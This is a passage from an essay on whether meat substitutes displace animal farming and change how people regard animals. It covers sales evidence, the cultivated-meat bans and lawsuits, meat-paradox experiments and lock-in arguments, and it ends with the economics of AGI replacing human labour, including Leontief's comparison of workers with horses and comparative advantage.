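Evidence on plant-based meat is less encouraging. In *Most plant-based meat alternative buyers also buy meat* (2022), Neuhofer and Lusk examined two years of grocery purchases by nearly 39,000 American households and found that about 86 per cent of those that bought plant-based meat also bought ground meat. Couture and Bryant rightly say that these households may still have replaced some of their meat with plant-based meat.

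The same study found that households did not spend less on ground meat after they first bought plant-based meat. These households spent about 13 per cent less on ground meat than other households, but probably because they were already eating less of it, rather than because the substitute displaced it.

This problem affects other evidence too. Couture and Bryant report that people who increased their consumption of plant-based meat were more likely to have cut down on animal meat. But someone who decides to eat less meat for their health may do both, and might have cut down just as much by eating lentils. In another survey that Couture and Bryant cite, 49 per cent of people who buy plant-based meat said they would otherwise have bought beef, and 38 per cent said chicken. If these answers were accurate, the displacement rate would be nearly 0.9. But people are not very good at saying what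 they would have done, and purchase records suggest that the true rate is much lower.

Economists can also estimate displacement from price changes. In *Meet the meatless* (2022), Zhao and colleagues used American retail sales and found that plant-based meat competes with chicken, turkey and fish, but that people tended to buy more beef and pork when plant-based meat became cheaper. Lusk and colleagues (2022) estimated that a 10 per cent cut in the price of plant-based meat would reduce American cattle production by about 0.15 per cent. Couture and Bryant rightly count this as evidence of displacement, but the effect is tiny. If it scaled in proportion to the price cut, halving the price would reduce production by less than 1 per cent.

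Part of the reason is that people buy little plant-based meat. It accounts for about 1 per cent of American retail meat sales, so even if every pound sold replaced a pound of meat from animals, the total would barely change. Growth rates can mislead when one market is much smaller than the other. Couture and Bryant point out that revenue from meat alternatives grew by 400 per cent between 2014 and 2023, compared with 56 per cent for fresh meat. If a country started out spending $100 billion on fresh meat and $1 billion on alternatives, those rates would add $56 billion to fresh meat sales and only $4 billion to sales of alternatives.

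Sales have since fallen in the United States. US shops sold about $1.2 billion of plant-based meat and seafood in 2024, 7 per cent less than in 2023, according to the Good Food Institute. Revenue at Beyond Meat, one of the best-known producers, fell from $465 million in 2021 to $326 million in 2024 and below $300 million in 2025. Many people seem to have tried the products once or twice and lost interest.

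Couture and Bryant argue that the meat and dairy industries have spent large sums on advertisements against plant-based products, which would be wasted if those products took no sales from meat and dairy. The spending shows that some producers were worried, but they may have been worried about future losses, and they could have been wrong.

### Would equal price, taste and convenience be enough?

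Today's plant-based meat usually costs more than animal meat and tastes worse, so its poor sales may not show how well a better product would sell. In *Price-, Taste-, and Convenience-Competitive Plant-Based Meat Would Not Currently Replace Meat*, Peacock (2023) concludes that matching animal meat on price, taste and convenience would probably not be enough for the large majority of consumers to replace it with plant-based meat, because social and psychological factors also influence what people eat. Many supporters of meat substitutes, by contrast, expect people to switch once the alternatives improve.

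Some evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between hypothetical products. In *If You Build It, Will They Eat It?* (2018), Slade asked Canadians to choose between burgers and told them that all the burgers tasted the same. He estimated that at equal prices 65 per cent would buy beef, 21 per cent a plant-based burger and 11 per cent a cultivated one. Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk (2020) ran a similar experiment with Americans, but didn't tell them that the products tasted the same. At equal prices, 72 per cent of those who chose a product chose beef, and adding brand names raised the figure to 80 per cent. Beef kept a majority even if the alternatives cost half as much.

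People in these experiments did not actually buy burgers, and they may not have believed that the burgers would taste the same. Letting them eat the products would be a better test. In 2025, the non-profit group NECTAR published blind tests in which more than 2,600 people compared 122 plant-based meats with animal versions. For 20 of the products, at least half the tasters rated the substitute as good as the meat or better, so the best products are getting close on taste but most are not.

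Blind tests show whether a company has copied the flavour, but shoppers can see from the label what they are buying. Someone who likes a nugget in a blind test may enjoy it less after learning that it contains no chicken. Peacock therefore wants researchers to run taste tests in which people know what they are eating, and to measure directly how much meat the products displace.

Convenience is easier to test in real shops. Piernas and colleagues (2021) studied 108 British supermarkets, 20 of which had moved some meat-free products into the meat aisle. Sales of meat-free products rose much more in those shops than in the others, but the researchers found no clear effect on meat sales. A small effect would have been hard to detect. If a shop sells 1,000 kg of meat and 20 kg of meat-free products a week, a 30 per cent increase in meat-free sales adds 6 kg. Even at a displacement rate of 1, meat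 sales would fall by only 0.6 per cent, which normal weekly variation could easily hide.

Couture and Bryant report that plant-based meat became cheaper than animal meat in the Netherlands in 2022. Most Dutch people still eat meat, so a lower price alone was not enough to make them stop, although the substitutes may also have tasted worse.

A substitute that matches meat on price, taste and convenience doesn't necessarily reduce A, the buyer's advantage from using the animal, to zero. Buyers may still prefer meat because their grandparents cooked it or because they distrust imitations.

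A commenter in the online thread *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat* objected that hardly anyone believes the market would shift automatically. Peacock replied that the view is widespread, and quoted a 2019 document from the Good Food Institute. More importantly, his conclusion leaves open the possibility that substitutes could replace a large share of meat. In the title of the revised version, published in the journal Appetite in 2026, he now says that such products would not currently replace "the majority" of meat consumption. In Slade's burger experiment, about a third of people chose something other than beef. If even half of them did so in practice, substitutes would have many times their present share of the market. Animal use would still be very large, but if the same held for chicken and fish, billions fewer animals might be born into farming each year.

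### Bans on cultivated meat

Some people may never be able to buy cultivated meat. Eight American states, which together contain more than a fifth of the country's population, have banned its sale, and Italy and Hungary have national bans. *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, by Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, is the main source for the details on the American states.

| Place | Year passed | How long it lasts |
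|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2023 | No end date |
| Florida | 2024 | No end date |
| Alabama | 2024 | No end date |
| Mississippi | 2025 | No end date |
| Montana | 2025 | No end date |
| Nebraska | 2025 | No end date |
| Indiana | 2025 | Until 30 June 2027 |
| Texas | 2025 | Until 1 September 2027 |
| Hungary | 2025 | No end date |
| South Dakota | 2026 | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2031 |

Louisiana passed a ban in 2026 that will take effect only if the US Supreme Court rules that such bans are constitutional, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Food Law in the States* (2026). In July, Dénes reported in *Újabb ország fordulhat szembe a műhússal Európában* (2026) that Romania might also introduce a ban, with heavy fines for sellers.

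The penalties are large for a small business. Italy can fine a company between €10,000 and €60,000 for each violation, according to GFI Europe's *Italy ban on cultivated meat cuts itself off from innovation*. In Florida, selling cultivated meat is a crime, and a restaurant can lose its permit. Other states have milder restrictions, such as requiring labels that say how the meat was made or barring public schools and universities from buying it.

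#### The reasons given

Legislators have given economic, cultural and health reasons for banning cultivated meat. Supporters of Florida's ban emphasised that the product was experimental and threatened the state's farmers. Governor Ron DeSantis stood behind a sign reading "Save Our Beef" when he announced that he had signed the ban, according to the Institute for Justice's *Florida Cultivated Meat Ban*. The institute is a law firm that represents Upside Foods in its challenge to the law. Upside says in its complaint that Florida did not cite concerns that cultivated meat was less healthy or safe than ordinary meat, according to DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026).

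Health is more prominent in the preamble to Hungary's National Assembly's *Act LXXXIX of 2025* (2025), which warns of "potential dangers" from unconventional ways of making food but identifies no specific illness or contaminant. It allows exceptions only for medical and veterinary use. The day before the vote, the agriculture minister, István Nagy, said that Hungarians would lose their identity if food production moved away from the land. Green Queen's *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Ban Cultivated Meat* reports that the European Commission called the ban "unnecessary" and "unjustified". Supporters of Italy's ban also appealed to food as part of national identity, according to Daily News Hungary's *Good news or a step backwards?*

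South Dakota's Republican governor, Larry Rhoden, is a rancher, but he vetoed a permanent ban on cultivated meat, objecting that it would protect local industries from competition and invite expensive lawsuits. He then signed a five-year ban as a compromise. Green Queen's *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat* (2026) reports that the state's cattle association preferred the temporary ban, partly because it feared that other markets would retaliate against ordinary farm products. The association also said it had confidence in the federal agencies that inspect cultivated meat.

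#### The Eleventh Circuit's ruling

Upside sued Florida in August 2024, arguing first that federal law overrides the state's ban. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 sets national standards for poultry and forbids states to add their own requirements about ingredients or the "premises, facilities and operations" of an inspected plant. Upside's plant has federal approval, so the company said Florida could not ban its chicken.

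On 23 March 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. Judge Brasher (2026), in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, wrote that the Act stops states from regulating what happens inside a plant, whereas Florida had banned a product without telling Upside how to make it. Upside had also argued that Florida was in effect banning an ingredient, cultivated cells. The court disagreed, partly because the Act does not describe ingredients at the level of cells (National Agricultural Law Center, *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*, 2026). The judges assumed, without deciding, that cultivated chicken counts as poultry under the Act.

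The court decided only that Upside was unlikely to win on preemption, and so refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. But the trial judge had already dismissed the preemption claims, and Upside did not appeal that dismissal, so this part of the case is over.

Upside can still argue that Florida's ban discriminates against businesses from other states or burdens trade between states too heavily. American courts read the Constitution as limiting a state's power to do either. If the judge finds that the ban discriminates, Florida will have to show that the ban serves a legitimate local purpose that no fairer measure could achieve. In May 2026 Upside asked the judge to strike down the ban as "economic protectionism" (Minsky, *Fla. Lab-Grown Meat Ban Lacks Legal Basis, Producer Says*, 2026). A judge in Texas has allowed a similar claim to go ahead (Institute for Justice, *Federal Judge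 Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban*, 2026).

The bans have probably not changed how many animals people eat so far, because Upside can make only a few minutes' worth of America's chicken. They could affect investment more. Upside told the court that the world's largest full-service restaurant company has its headquarters in Florida. A national chain has less reason to offer cultivated chicken if it can't serve it in Florida or Texas, and a producer that can't win such customers will find it harder to finance a large factory.

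### May's argument

The philosopher Josh May, writing with Victor Kumar, doubts that better technology will be enough. May argues in *The Promise of Lab-Grown Meat* that farmed meat stays cheap because producers receive subsidies and don't pay for the damage they do to the environment and public health. So buyers may have no financial reason to choose cultivated meat, even if companies learn to make it on a large scale, and some will reject it for cultural or political reasons. May concludes that if consumers won't embrace it automatically, "new technology is no substitute for moral and political change". People will have to be convinced that factory farming is seriously wrong, rather than an unfortunate necessity.

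The evidence supports May's premise that most people won't switch by themselves, at least with today's products and attitudes. It is less clear that the necessary political change has to be moral. Upside's lawyers are fighting Florida's ban by appealing to free trade between states, and Rhoden vetoed South Dakota's permanent ban partly for the same reason. Neither argument depends on animal welfare. A government could also cut meat subsidies to save money, or support cultivated meat to reduce imports, as China might.

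The more a policy burdens voters, the harder it is to pass without moral conviction. Most voters can ignore the legalisation of cultivated meat. A tax that doubled the price of beef would cost them money every week, and a ban on slaughter would take away a food that most of them still preferred. Arguments about budgets and trade policy seem unlikely to persuade a majority to accept that. Concern about the climate or disease might justify a tax, but would not obviously justify closing a small, clean farm.

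May does not think people must believe that factory farming is wrong before they try new products such as cultivated meat. He expects some to try cultivated meat, like it, and then find this easier to admit, because they no longer need to defend what they eat.

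## Does replacing animals change how people regard them?

Meat eaters rate an animal's mind slightly lower when something reminds them that the animal is food. People who no longer ate meat might therefore find it easier to take animals seriously, as May expects. But the experiments behind this idea measure small shifts over a few minutes. In a large American study, people who read about new meat substitutes were slightly less opposed to animal farming than people who read about another topic. Nobody seems to have followed people for years after a cheaper or tastier product led them to give up meat.

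If the hopeful view is right, substitution could cause moral change. A substitute lowers A, a person's advantage from using the animal. People who no longer need to defend what they eat would then come to care more about animals, which raises M, the most they would sacrifice to avoid doing wrong. They might then give up uses of animals that have no substitute.

### How people think about the animals they eat

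Most people like animals and like meat, which psychologists call the meat paradox. It can produce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A person can relieve the discomfort by giving up meat or by deciding that animals such as cows don't feel very much.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef had only an indirect effect on how much they thought a cow could suffer.

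Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, ran three studies with students at an Australian university. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, fear and memory, and said whether they would eat each one. The more mental capacity the students attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). These correlations don't show which came first, since people may avoid eating animals they already consider intelligent.

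The second study tested whether thinking about meat changes how people rate an animal's mind. Students saw a picture of a cow or a sheep, read that it would move to another paddock and eat grass, and rated its mind. Five minutes later they saw the other animal, read that workers would kill and butcher it for supermarkets, and rated its mind.

In the third study, 120 students rated a cow or a sheep, then wrote an essay about where meat comes from. Half expected to taste roast beef or lamb afterwards, and the other half apples. Before anyone ate, they all rated a second animal. Eight other students had dropped out because they didn't want to eat meat.

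In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies online with 959 meat eaters and got similar results. The table gives the average ratings of the animals' minds on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who rated the animals | First animal | Second animal | What happened before the second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 meat-eating students | 4.30 | 4.08 | They read that it would become meat |
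| 57 vegetarian students | 5.06 | 5.07 | They read that it would become meat |
| 959 meat eaters in the replication | 4.81 | 4.66 | They read that it would become meat |
| Students expecting to eat meat | 4.31 | 4.03 | They wrote about where meat comes from |
| Students expecting to eat apples | 4.40 | 4.38 | They wrote about where meat comes from |

The animal bound for slaughter always came second, so the drop might have reflected boredom or the order of the questions. But ratings didn't fall among vegetarians or students expecting apples, which makes those explanations less likely. The effect therefore seems real, but it is small, at 0.15 of a point in the replication.

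The apple comparison is the best evidence that people play down animals' minds because they are about to eat meat. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that study, so its result still rests on 120 students. The study also provides only weak evidence that playing down an animal's mind makes people feel better. The students expecting meat did not feel significantly worse than the others, and those who lowered their ratings the most reported only slightly fewer bad feelings.

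People may also think less of an animal's mind simply because it is classed as food. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, an animal none of them was likely to eat. One group read only that it lived there, and another that storms often knocked it out of trees and killed it. A third read that local people collected and ate those killed by storms, and a fourth that local people hunted and ate it. The two groups who read about people eating the animal thought it less able to suffer than the other groups did, whether or not it had been hunted. Reading only that storms killed it made no difference. The direct effect on how far people thought it deserved moral treatment was too weak to be statistically convincing.

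### Would giving up meat reverse the effect?

Dello-Iacovo cites research by Bratanova, Bastian and their colleagues as evidence that eating animal products makes people see less mind in animals, and suggests that replacing those products could start a "virtuous cycle". But nobody in the tree kangaroo study ate anything, and the Australian students rated the animals before their meal. Only Loughnan and colleagues measured attitudes after people had eaten meat, and they compared a meat snack with nuts, so the people given nuts had not stopped eating meat in general.

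Many people become vegetarian because they already believe that animals have rich minds, so the vegetarians' higher ratings may not show that giving up meat changes how people regard animals. A person who switches to a substitute burger because it is cheaper hasn't acted on that belief. Bastian and colleagues also warn against comparing the two groups directly, because the vegetarians were older on average and were recruited near a vegetarian restaurant.

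Seeing more mind in animals might not change behaviour much either. Jacobs and colleagues found that people who saw more mind in animals in general were hardly less willing to eat them. The correlation between perceived mind and willingness to eat was −0.06 across people, compared with −0.45 across animals. People have fairly settled ideas about which animals are food, and someone who thinks highly of pigs may think even more highly of dogs.

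Researchers in Britain also tested the theory with an exercise that makes people feel good about themselves. If meat eaters play down animals' minds to avoid thinking badly of themselves, the exercise should give them less reason to do so. In two experiments with about 245 people each, it led meat eaters to judge eating animals more wrong, but a third experiment with 719 people did not reproduce the result.

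### When people read about substitutes

In *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, a study for the Sentience Institute, Harris (2020) tested how news of better substitutes affects people's attitudes. Harris randomly assigned 1,502 Americans to read one of four short articles, about cultivated meat, plant-based products that closely imitate meat, simpler plant-based foods, or the use of mobile phone data to prevent traffic jams. They then answered five questions about animal farming, such as whether they would support a ban on slaughterhouses or join a demonstration against factory farms.

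People who had read an article about either cultivated meat or close imitations of meat opposed animal farming less, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to one reader in six moving down a full point. The two articles had similar effects, but the one about simpler plant-based foods had none. Harris also describes an earlier experiment by Macdonald and Vivalt, in which messages about the harms of farming changed ethical beliefs less if they mentioned cultivated meat.

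Readers may have expected technology to solve the problem and so seen less need for a ban. They did not seem to be excusing themselves by thinking less of animals, because the articles had no significant effect on how they rated animals' minds or on speciesism, the view that a being matters less because of its species. These results are also weak evidence against the hope that alternatives help people see animals more clearly, since reading about one did not have that effect.

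News that problems are being dealt with doesn't always reduce opposition. In a related experiment with 1,520 people, Mathur (2022) found that reading about welfare reforms, such as the move from caged to cage-free eggs, had no significant effect on opposition to animal farming. Reading about current farming practices increased opposition somewhat.

Reading about a product is very different from eating it for years. News of a coming substitute could make people more complacent while most still eat meat, yet the substitute itself could make them more sympathetic to animals once they depend on it. Harris's results are therefore more useful for choosing what to put in a campaign leaflet than for predicting attitudes in 2060.

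### Moral change over decades

All these experiments ended within an hour or so, and surveys haven't run for very long. Sentience Institute asked Americans about animal farming in its *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* in 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021. Four surveys in five years aren't enough to tell whether a change is lasting.

The answers also depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Dello-Iacovo reports that 47 per cent of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses in one poll. The research group Rethink Priorities worded the question more critically and found 16 to 20 per cent support. Support fell to 8 per cent when people knew they would have to explain their answer. These differences are far larger than the effects in the experiments. The share of Americans who say they are vegetarian has stayed at roughly 3 to 5 per cent since about 2000.

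Bastian and colleagues accept that most people don't feel uneasy every time they eat a steak. They suggest that repeated discomfort over a lifetime may produce a fixed view of farm animals, which a culture can then pass on. If so, the view could outlast meat eating and might fade only when new generations grew up without needing it. Studies of today's students can't test this.

Of the historical cases in Hopster and colleagues' study of technology and morals, the contraceptive pill is the closest parallel to the hope that replacing animals will change how people regard them. The pill separated sex from pregnancy and so removed a practical reason for strict sexual rules. The share of Americans who thought sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 55 per cent by the 2010s. Women's paid work and growing individualism probably contributed too, but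 the example shows that people can revise a moral rule over several decades once the practical reason for it has weakened.

A technology can change morals for a very long time without improving them, as the plough did. In societies that farmed with ploughs, men did most of the fieldwork, because ploughing took upper-body strength and was hard to combine with childcare. Those societies still have less equal views about gender than societies that used hoes and digging sticks, even after economists allow for income, religion and other differences. The effect is small, but it has lasted long after most people stopped farming.

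Hopster and colleagues also point out that technology can make animals more or less visible. Campaigners film inside farms and spread the footage on social media, while industrial farming keeps most animals out of sight. Cultivated meat could have either effect, because people would have less reason to look away from slaughter but also less reason to think about chickens at all.

Hochschartner thinks people were obviously more willing to accept the case against whaling after kerosene arrived. The history of whaling only partly supports this, because the protests that helped end whaling came about a century after kerosene. People also still race horses, which suggests that replacing animals doesn't automatically lead to sympathy for them.

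### Two ways for animal farming to end

Dello-Iacovo compares two ways animal farming could end, one driven mainly by social change and the other mainly by technology. He calls the end socially driven if halving the social efforts behind it would be more likely to prevent it than halving the technological efforts. Nobody can run this test, but it shows that he doesn't expect either cause to work alone.

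In 2022 he thought the world was on a technological path, because vegetarianism was growing slowly, if at all, while companies such as Beyond Meat were growing fast. He cited a forecast that the global market for plant-based meat would nearly double between 2022 and 2027. American sales of plant-based meat have since fallen, and so has Beyond Meat's revenue, so his point about fast growth is out of date. Neither path now seems to be leading quickly to the end of animal farming.

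#### Would the change last?

He expects people who give up animal products for ethical reasons to persist longer than those who do it for health or the environment. As evidence, he cites a survey of the reasons current and former vegetarians and vegans gave.

| Reason | Current vegetarians and vegans | Former vegetarians and vegans |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 69% | 58% |
| Animal protection | 68% | 27% |
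| Environment | 59% | 22% |

The figures suggest that health alone is a weak motive for sticking to the diet. But concern for the environment separates the two groups just as sharply as concern for animals does, so the survey doesn't show that moral concern for animals in particular keeps people on the diet. Some people may also have found new reasons after changing their diet. Dello-Iacovo accepts that this happens, and it would support the hopeful view.

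He uses the term "rubber banding" for progress that snaps back. Suppose a campaign frees 10 million hens from cages, and six years later the industry puts them all back. The hens have gained 60 million cage-free years, and the gain then stops. Or the industry may leave those hens cage-free but defeat every campaign the first one inspired elsewhere. Then 10 million hens go on benefiting each year, but progress is no faster than it would have been otherwise.

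Laws can make a change harder to undo, though legislators and courts can still reverse them. Technology is more durable in that people rarely forget how to make something. But knowing how to grow meat wouldn't keep people from farming animals if farming became cheaper again, or if a global catastrophe destroyed the factories. A society that had come to think slaughter was wrong would have an additional reason not to go back. Dello-Iacovo says that most well-known moral victories have lasted, but warns that people may be less likely to remember those that didn't last.

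#### Wild animals and artificial minds

Dello-Iacovo prefers social change mainly because concern for farm animals might spread to other beings. Wild animals vastly outnumber farm animals, and many suffer from hunger, disease and predators. Whether people would help them depends on why they had stopped farming animals. People who had learned that humans should leave animals alone might refuse to help a starving deer, while those who had learned that suffering is bad whoever experiences it might try to help, perhaps so clumsily that they did more harm than good.

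He makes a similar argument about AI systems that could have experiences. If people came to care about chickens because chickens can suffer, they might be quicker to care about a computer program that could suffer too. Switching to cheaper substitutes for meat would set no such precedent. This is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence that concern for animals carries over to AI.

If people build a powerful AI that follows human values while most of them still eat meat, it may help them farm animals more efficiently. That is a reason to end animal farming as soon as possible by whatever means, even if ending it more slowly, for moral reasons, would set a better example. Dello-Iacovo was writing about human-level AI arriving by 2100. Some forecasters now expect it within years rather than decades, which would leave very little time for a moral campaign to succeed first.

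Replacing animals with technology may also cause less conflict than a moral campaign, as the American Civil War suggests. Overall, Dello-Iacovo moved only slightly towards thinking that a socially driven end to animal use would be better in the long run.

### The lock-in objection

Some animal advocates worry that substitutes could succeed too soon and lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse.

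1. People can end a wrong for moral reasons only while they are still committing it.
2. If a cheaper or tastier substitute replaces animal farming, people will have ended it for their own convenience.
3. Nobody is likely to restart animal farming on a large scale, so the chance to give it up for moral reasons won't come again.
4. Giving up something valuable because it is wrong teaches a society to do so again, and a convenient switch doesn't.

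If so, substitution would permanently deprive people of a lesson that could have protected later victims. A ban passed after farming had disappeared would not restore the lesson, because nobody would have to give anything up. It might even make people overconfident about their morals. They might also get used to waiting for technology whenever doing right requires sacrifice. Meanwhile, smaller uses, such as farming animals for fashion or insects for materials, could continue and grow, because people would never have decided that using animals was wrong.

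The argument depends on the substitute replacing nearly everything, which is unlikely. In Slade's burger experiment, about two-thirds of people chose beef when the burgers cost the same. If substitutes replaced four-fifths of meat, voters would still have to decide whether to ban the rest, and people who preferred meat would be giving something up. Some people who took the lock-in objection seriously therefore now favour developing substitutes faster, then campaigning hard for a ban once meat consumption has fallen to about a fifth of today's level.

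Attitudes can also change after a use has ended. People could conclude that their grandparents were wrong to keep hens in cages, and vote accordingly on fur or animal experiments. They might find this easier if they no longer ate eggs from hens.

The claim that moral victories teach a general lesson is probably the weakest part of the argument. Abolition inspired later reformers, but the British went on using indentured labour and slave-grown cotton, so they hadn't learned to reject every profitable form of coercion.

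Waiting would also be terrible for the animals. If a substitute could replace all the chickens Americans eat, delaying it ten years in the hope of a moral victory would mean slaughtering about 80 billion more, and the campaign might still fail. There is also something objectionable about leaving animals to suffer so that humans can learn from ending it. A defender of waiting could reply that future victims might be far more numerous, but that requires confidence that the lesson would help them, and there isn't much evidence that it would.

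### Does a selfish switch leave a moral failing in place?

In *Lab-grown meat could let humanity ignore a serious moral failing*, the philosopher Ben Bramble (2017) raises a related worry about character. He argues that people will probably switch because cultivated meat is cheap, healthy or good for the environment, not for the sake of animals. Whatever allowed them to ignore factory farming would then remain. He suggests this includes a lack of curiosity about what other beings' lives are like and a readiness to accept poor excuses from cultural leaders.

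Bramble's argument rests on consequences rather than on the view, held by some philosophers, that acting for moral reasons matters in itself. He worries that people who lack curiosity about others may have shallower relationships and get less out of art and literature. They may also ignore other groups in great need, or be easier for unscrupulous leaders to manipulate. Even so, he thinks we should probably accept cultivated meat, because the benefit to animals is so large and people are unlikely to end factory farming for moral reasons.

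Bramble is right that a cheaper burger doesn't make anyone more curious or compassionate, but the same failing remains if people keep eating slaughtered meat. His worry counts against cultivated meat only if people would otherwise have confronted that failing. He also treats indifference as the reason people tolerate factory farming, whereas experiments by Bastian and colleagues suggest that it is partly a result of eating meat. To the extent that they are right, switching to cultivated meat for selfish reasons would still remove one cause of that indifference.

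Other philosophers argue that producing meat without animals is itself moral progress. They assume that people won't stop eating meat soon, and conclude that the quickest way to end the suffering in factory farms, and much of the pollution, is to make meat differently. They add that calling an animal edible has been morally troubling because eating it usually involves harming it. If companies can grow beef without harming a cow, saying that cows are edible would no longer be troubling.

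Whether replacing animals counts as moral progress depends on whether the term refers to how people treat animals or what they think of them. Moral change, as defined here, requires people to be willing to give something up, so a purely selfish switch would not qualify, though it could still benefit animals enormously.

Loughborough University's *Moral people should support ‘lab-grown’ meat, even if they reject conventional meat* describes the philosopher Josh Milburn's defence of cultivated meat, which, like Bramble's argument, starts from character. Milburn argues that a virtuous person would probably avoid meat from conventional farms but could reasonably support cultivated meat, or even eat it. In *Against Flesh*, Bramble takes a stricter view than in his earlier essay, arguing that there is something morally "off" about eating the flesh of sentient beings, however people produce it.

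The tree kangaroo experiment gives some reason to take the stricter view seriously. Participants thought the animal less able to suffer when they read that people ate it, even if nobody had killed it. Cultivated beef might have a similar effect, because people would still think of cows as food even if nobody slaughtered them. A society that lived on beans would have less reason to think of cows that way, but far fewer people seem willing to switch to beans than to cultivated beef.

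## What happens to humans if AGI can do their work more cheaply?

In all the cases so far, humans decided whether to go on using an animal or another person. If AGI could do nearly all human work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, humans would themselves face a cheaper substitute. Their wages could fall too low to live on, even if they could still do useful work. Whether they prospered would then depend on what they owned and how much political power they kept.

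Most people rely on work for their income, as farm horses relied on it for their feed. If their work were no longer needed, they would be worse off unless something else replaced their wages.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, compared workers with horses several times between the 1960s and the 1980s. In a 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he argued that steam power had replaced human muscle but made human minds more valuable, because someone had to control the machines. He thought computers were now replacing minds too. A machine could in principle replace any worker who followed specific instructions, and that worker was no more guaranteed another job than a horse that had lost its place on a farm. Accepting lower pay would only delay the change, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor only for a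 while, because tractors kept improving and a horse needs a minimum amount of food.

Leontief thought people could avoid the horse's fate because they can reason and vote. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). The average working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then stopped falling. He wanted the government to shorten it further and make up the lost income through taxes and benefits.

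Most economists rejected Leontief's comparison, largely because the unemployment he feared didn't arrive. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that American unemployment was above 10 per cent in late 1982, when Leontief was warning of a chronic rise, but later fell to 5.5 per cent or less several times. Leontief had said little about new industries. People could work far fewer hours if they were content with the goods of 1848, but they keep wanting things that nobody made then. Farming's share of American workers fell from more than a quarter to 2 or 3 per cent in about fifty years, and the people who left found other work. The blog credits Leontief with foreseeing greater inequality, though.

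However, horses also found new work for decades after the railways came. Some people had expected bicycles to replace them, as the historian Matthew Lowenstein recalls in an interview with the Hoover Institution. But railways and bicycles were narrow substitutes that took over only some of the horse's jobs, while the engine was a general one. Every machine so far has been a narrow substitute for humans, whereas AGI would by definition be general. Leontief's failed forecast is therefore a good reason to distrust predictions that a general substitute is about to arrive, but it is little evidence of what would happen once one did.

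### Useful work at a wage nobody can live on

Some economists argue that people will always have useful work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of some other output to do it than another worker would. Someone who is worse at everything can still have a comparative advantage in something.

Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But ploughing an acre means 5 fewer ton-miles of haulage if the horse does it and 10 fewer if the tractor does, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who owns both has 3 acres to plough each day and can sell any spare haulage.

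| | Tractor alone | Tractor and horse |
|---|---|---|
| Acres the tractor ploughs | 3 | 2 |
| Acres the horse ploughs | 0 | 1 |
| Ton-miles left to sell | 20 | 30 |

The horse adds 10 ton-miles of haulage a day. At 10 cents a ton-mile, it brings in $1 a day, so it is worth keeping if its upkeep is 60 cents a day. If the price falls to 5 cents, the horse brings in only 50 cents and the farmer is better off without it, even though it can haul as much as before.

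The price of haulage will probably fall, because farmers can buy more tractors. If a tractor costs $2 a day to own and run, hauls 50 ton-miles a day, and competition pushes the price of haulage down to that cost, each ton-mile will sell for 4 cents. A horse that hauls 10 ton-miles a day then earns 40 cents, a fifth of the tractor's daily cost, because the tractor could do the same haulage in a fifth of a day. Every improvement that makes tractors cheaper reduces what the horse can earn.

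Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds much the same for people in a model where computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, which is what that power could earn elsewhere. If a computer could do a bookkeeper's daily work with processor time worth $30, no employer would pay the bookkeeper more than $30 a day. If the processor time were worth 30 cents, the bookkeeper could still find work, but for no more than 30 cents a day.

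Comparative advantage therefore guarantees useful work but not a living wage. Restrepo is fairly optimistic about wages, because average wages in the model stay above their pre-AGI level even though labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. But output in the model grows in direct proportion to computing power and labour, so AI never takes scarce resources away from people. If machines and people had to compete for land or energy, the result could be much worse.

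### Tabarrok's three replies

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect humans to do better than horses.

#### Humans and AI are imperfect substitutes

Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. For AI to be a perfect substitute for humans, an AI that did the work of ten programmers would also have to be able to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Economists find that even graduates and non-graduates are not perfect substitutes, so Tabarrok thinks it unlikely that AI and humans would be. When abilities differ in this way, adding more AI lets people and AI each specialise, so a person can produce more. By contrast, he says, engines were about 100 times better than horses at nearly everything.

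The history of the tractor doesn't fit this very well. Horses kept the job of cultivating corn only until engineers designed a tractor for it. In the example above, the tractor is five times better at ploughing and ten times better at hauling, so the two are imperfect substitutes, but the horse can still cost more than it earns. Tabarrok accepts part of this objection. He says people might produce more and still earn less if AI made their products so abundant that prices fell faster than output rose.

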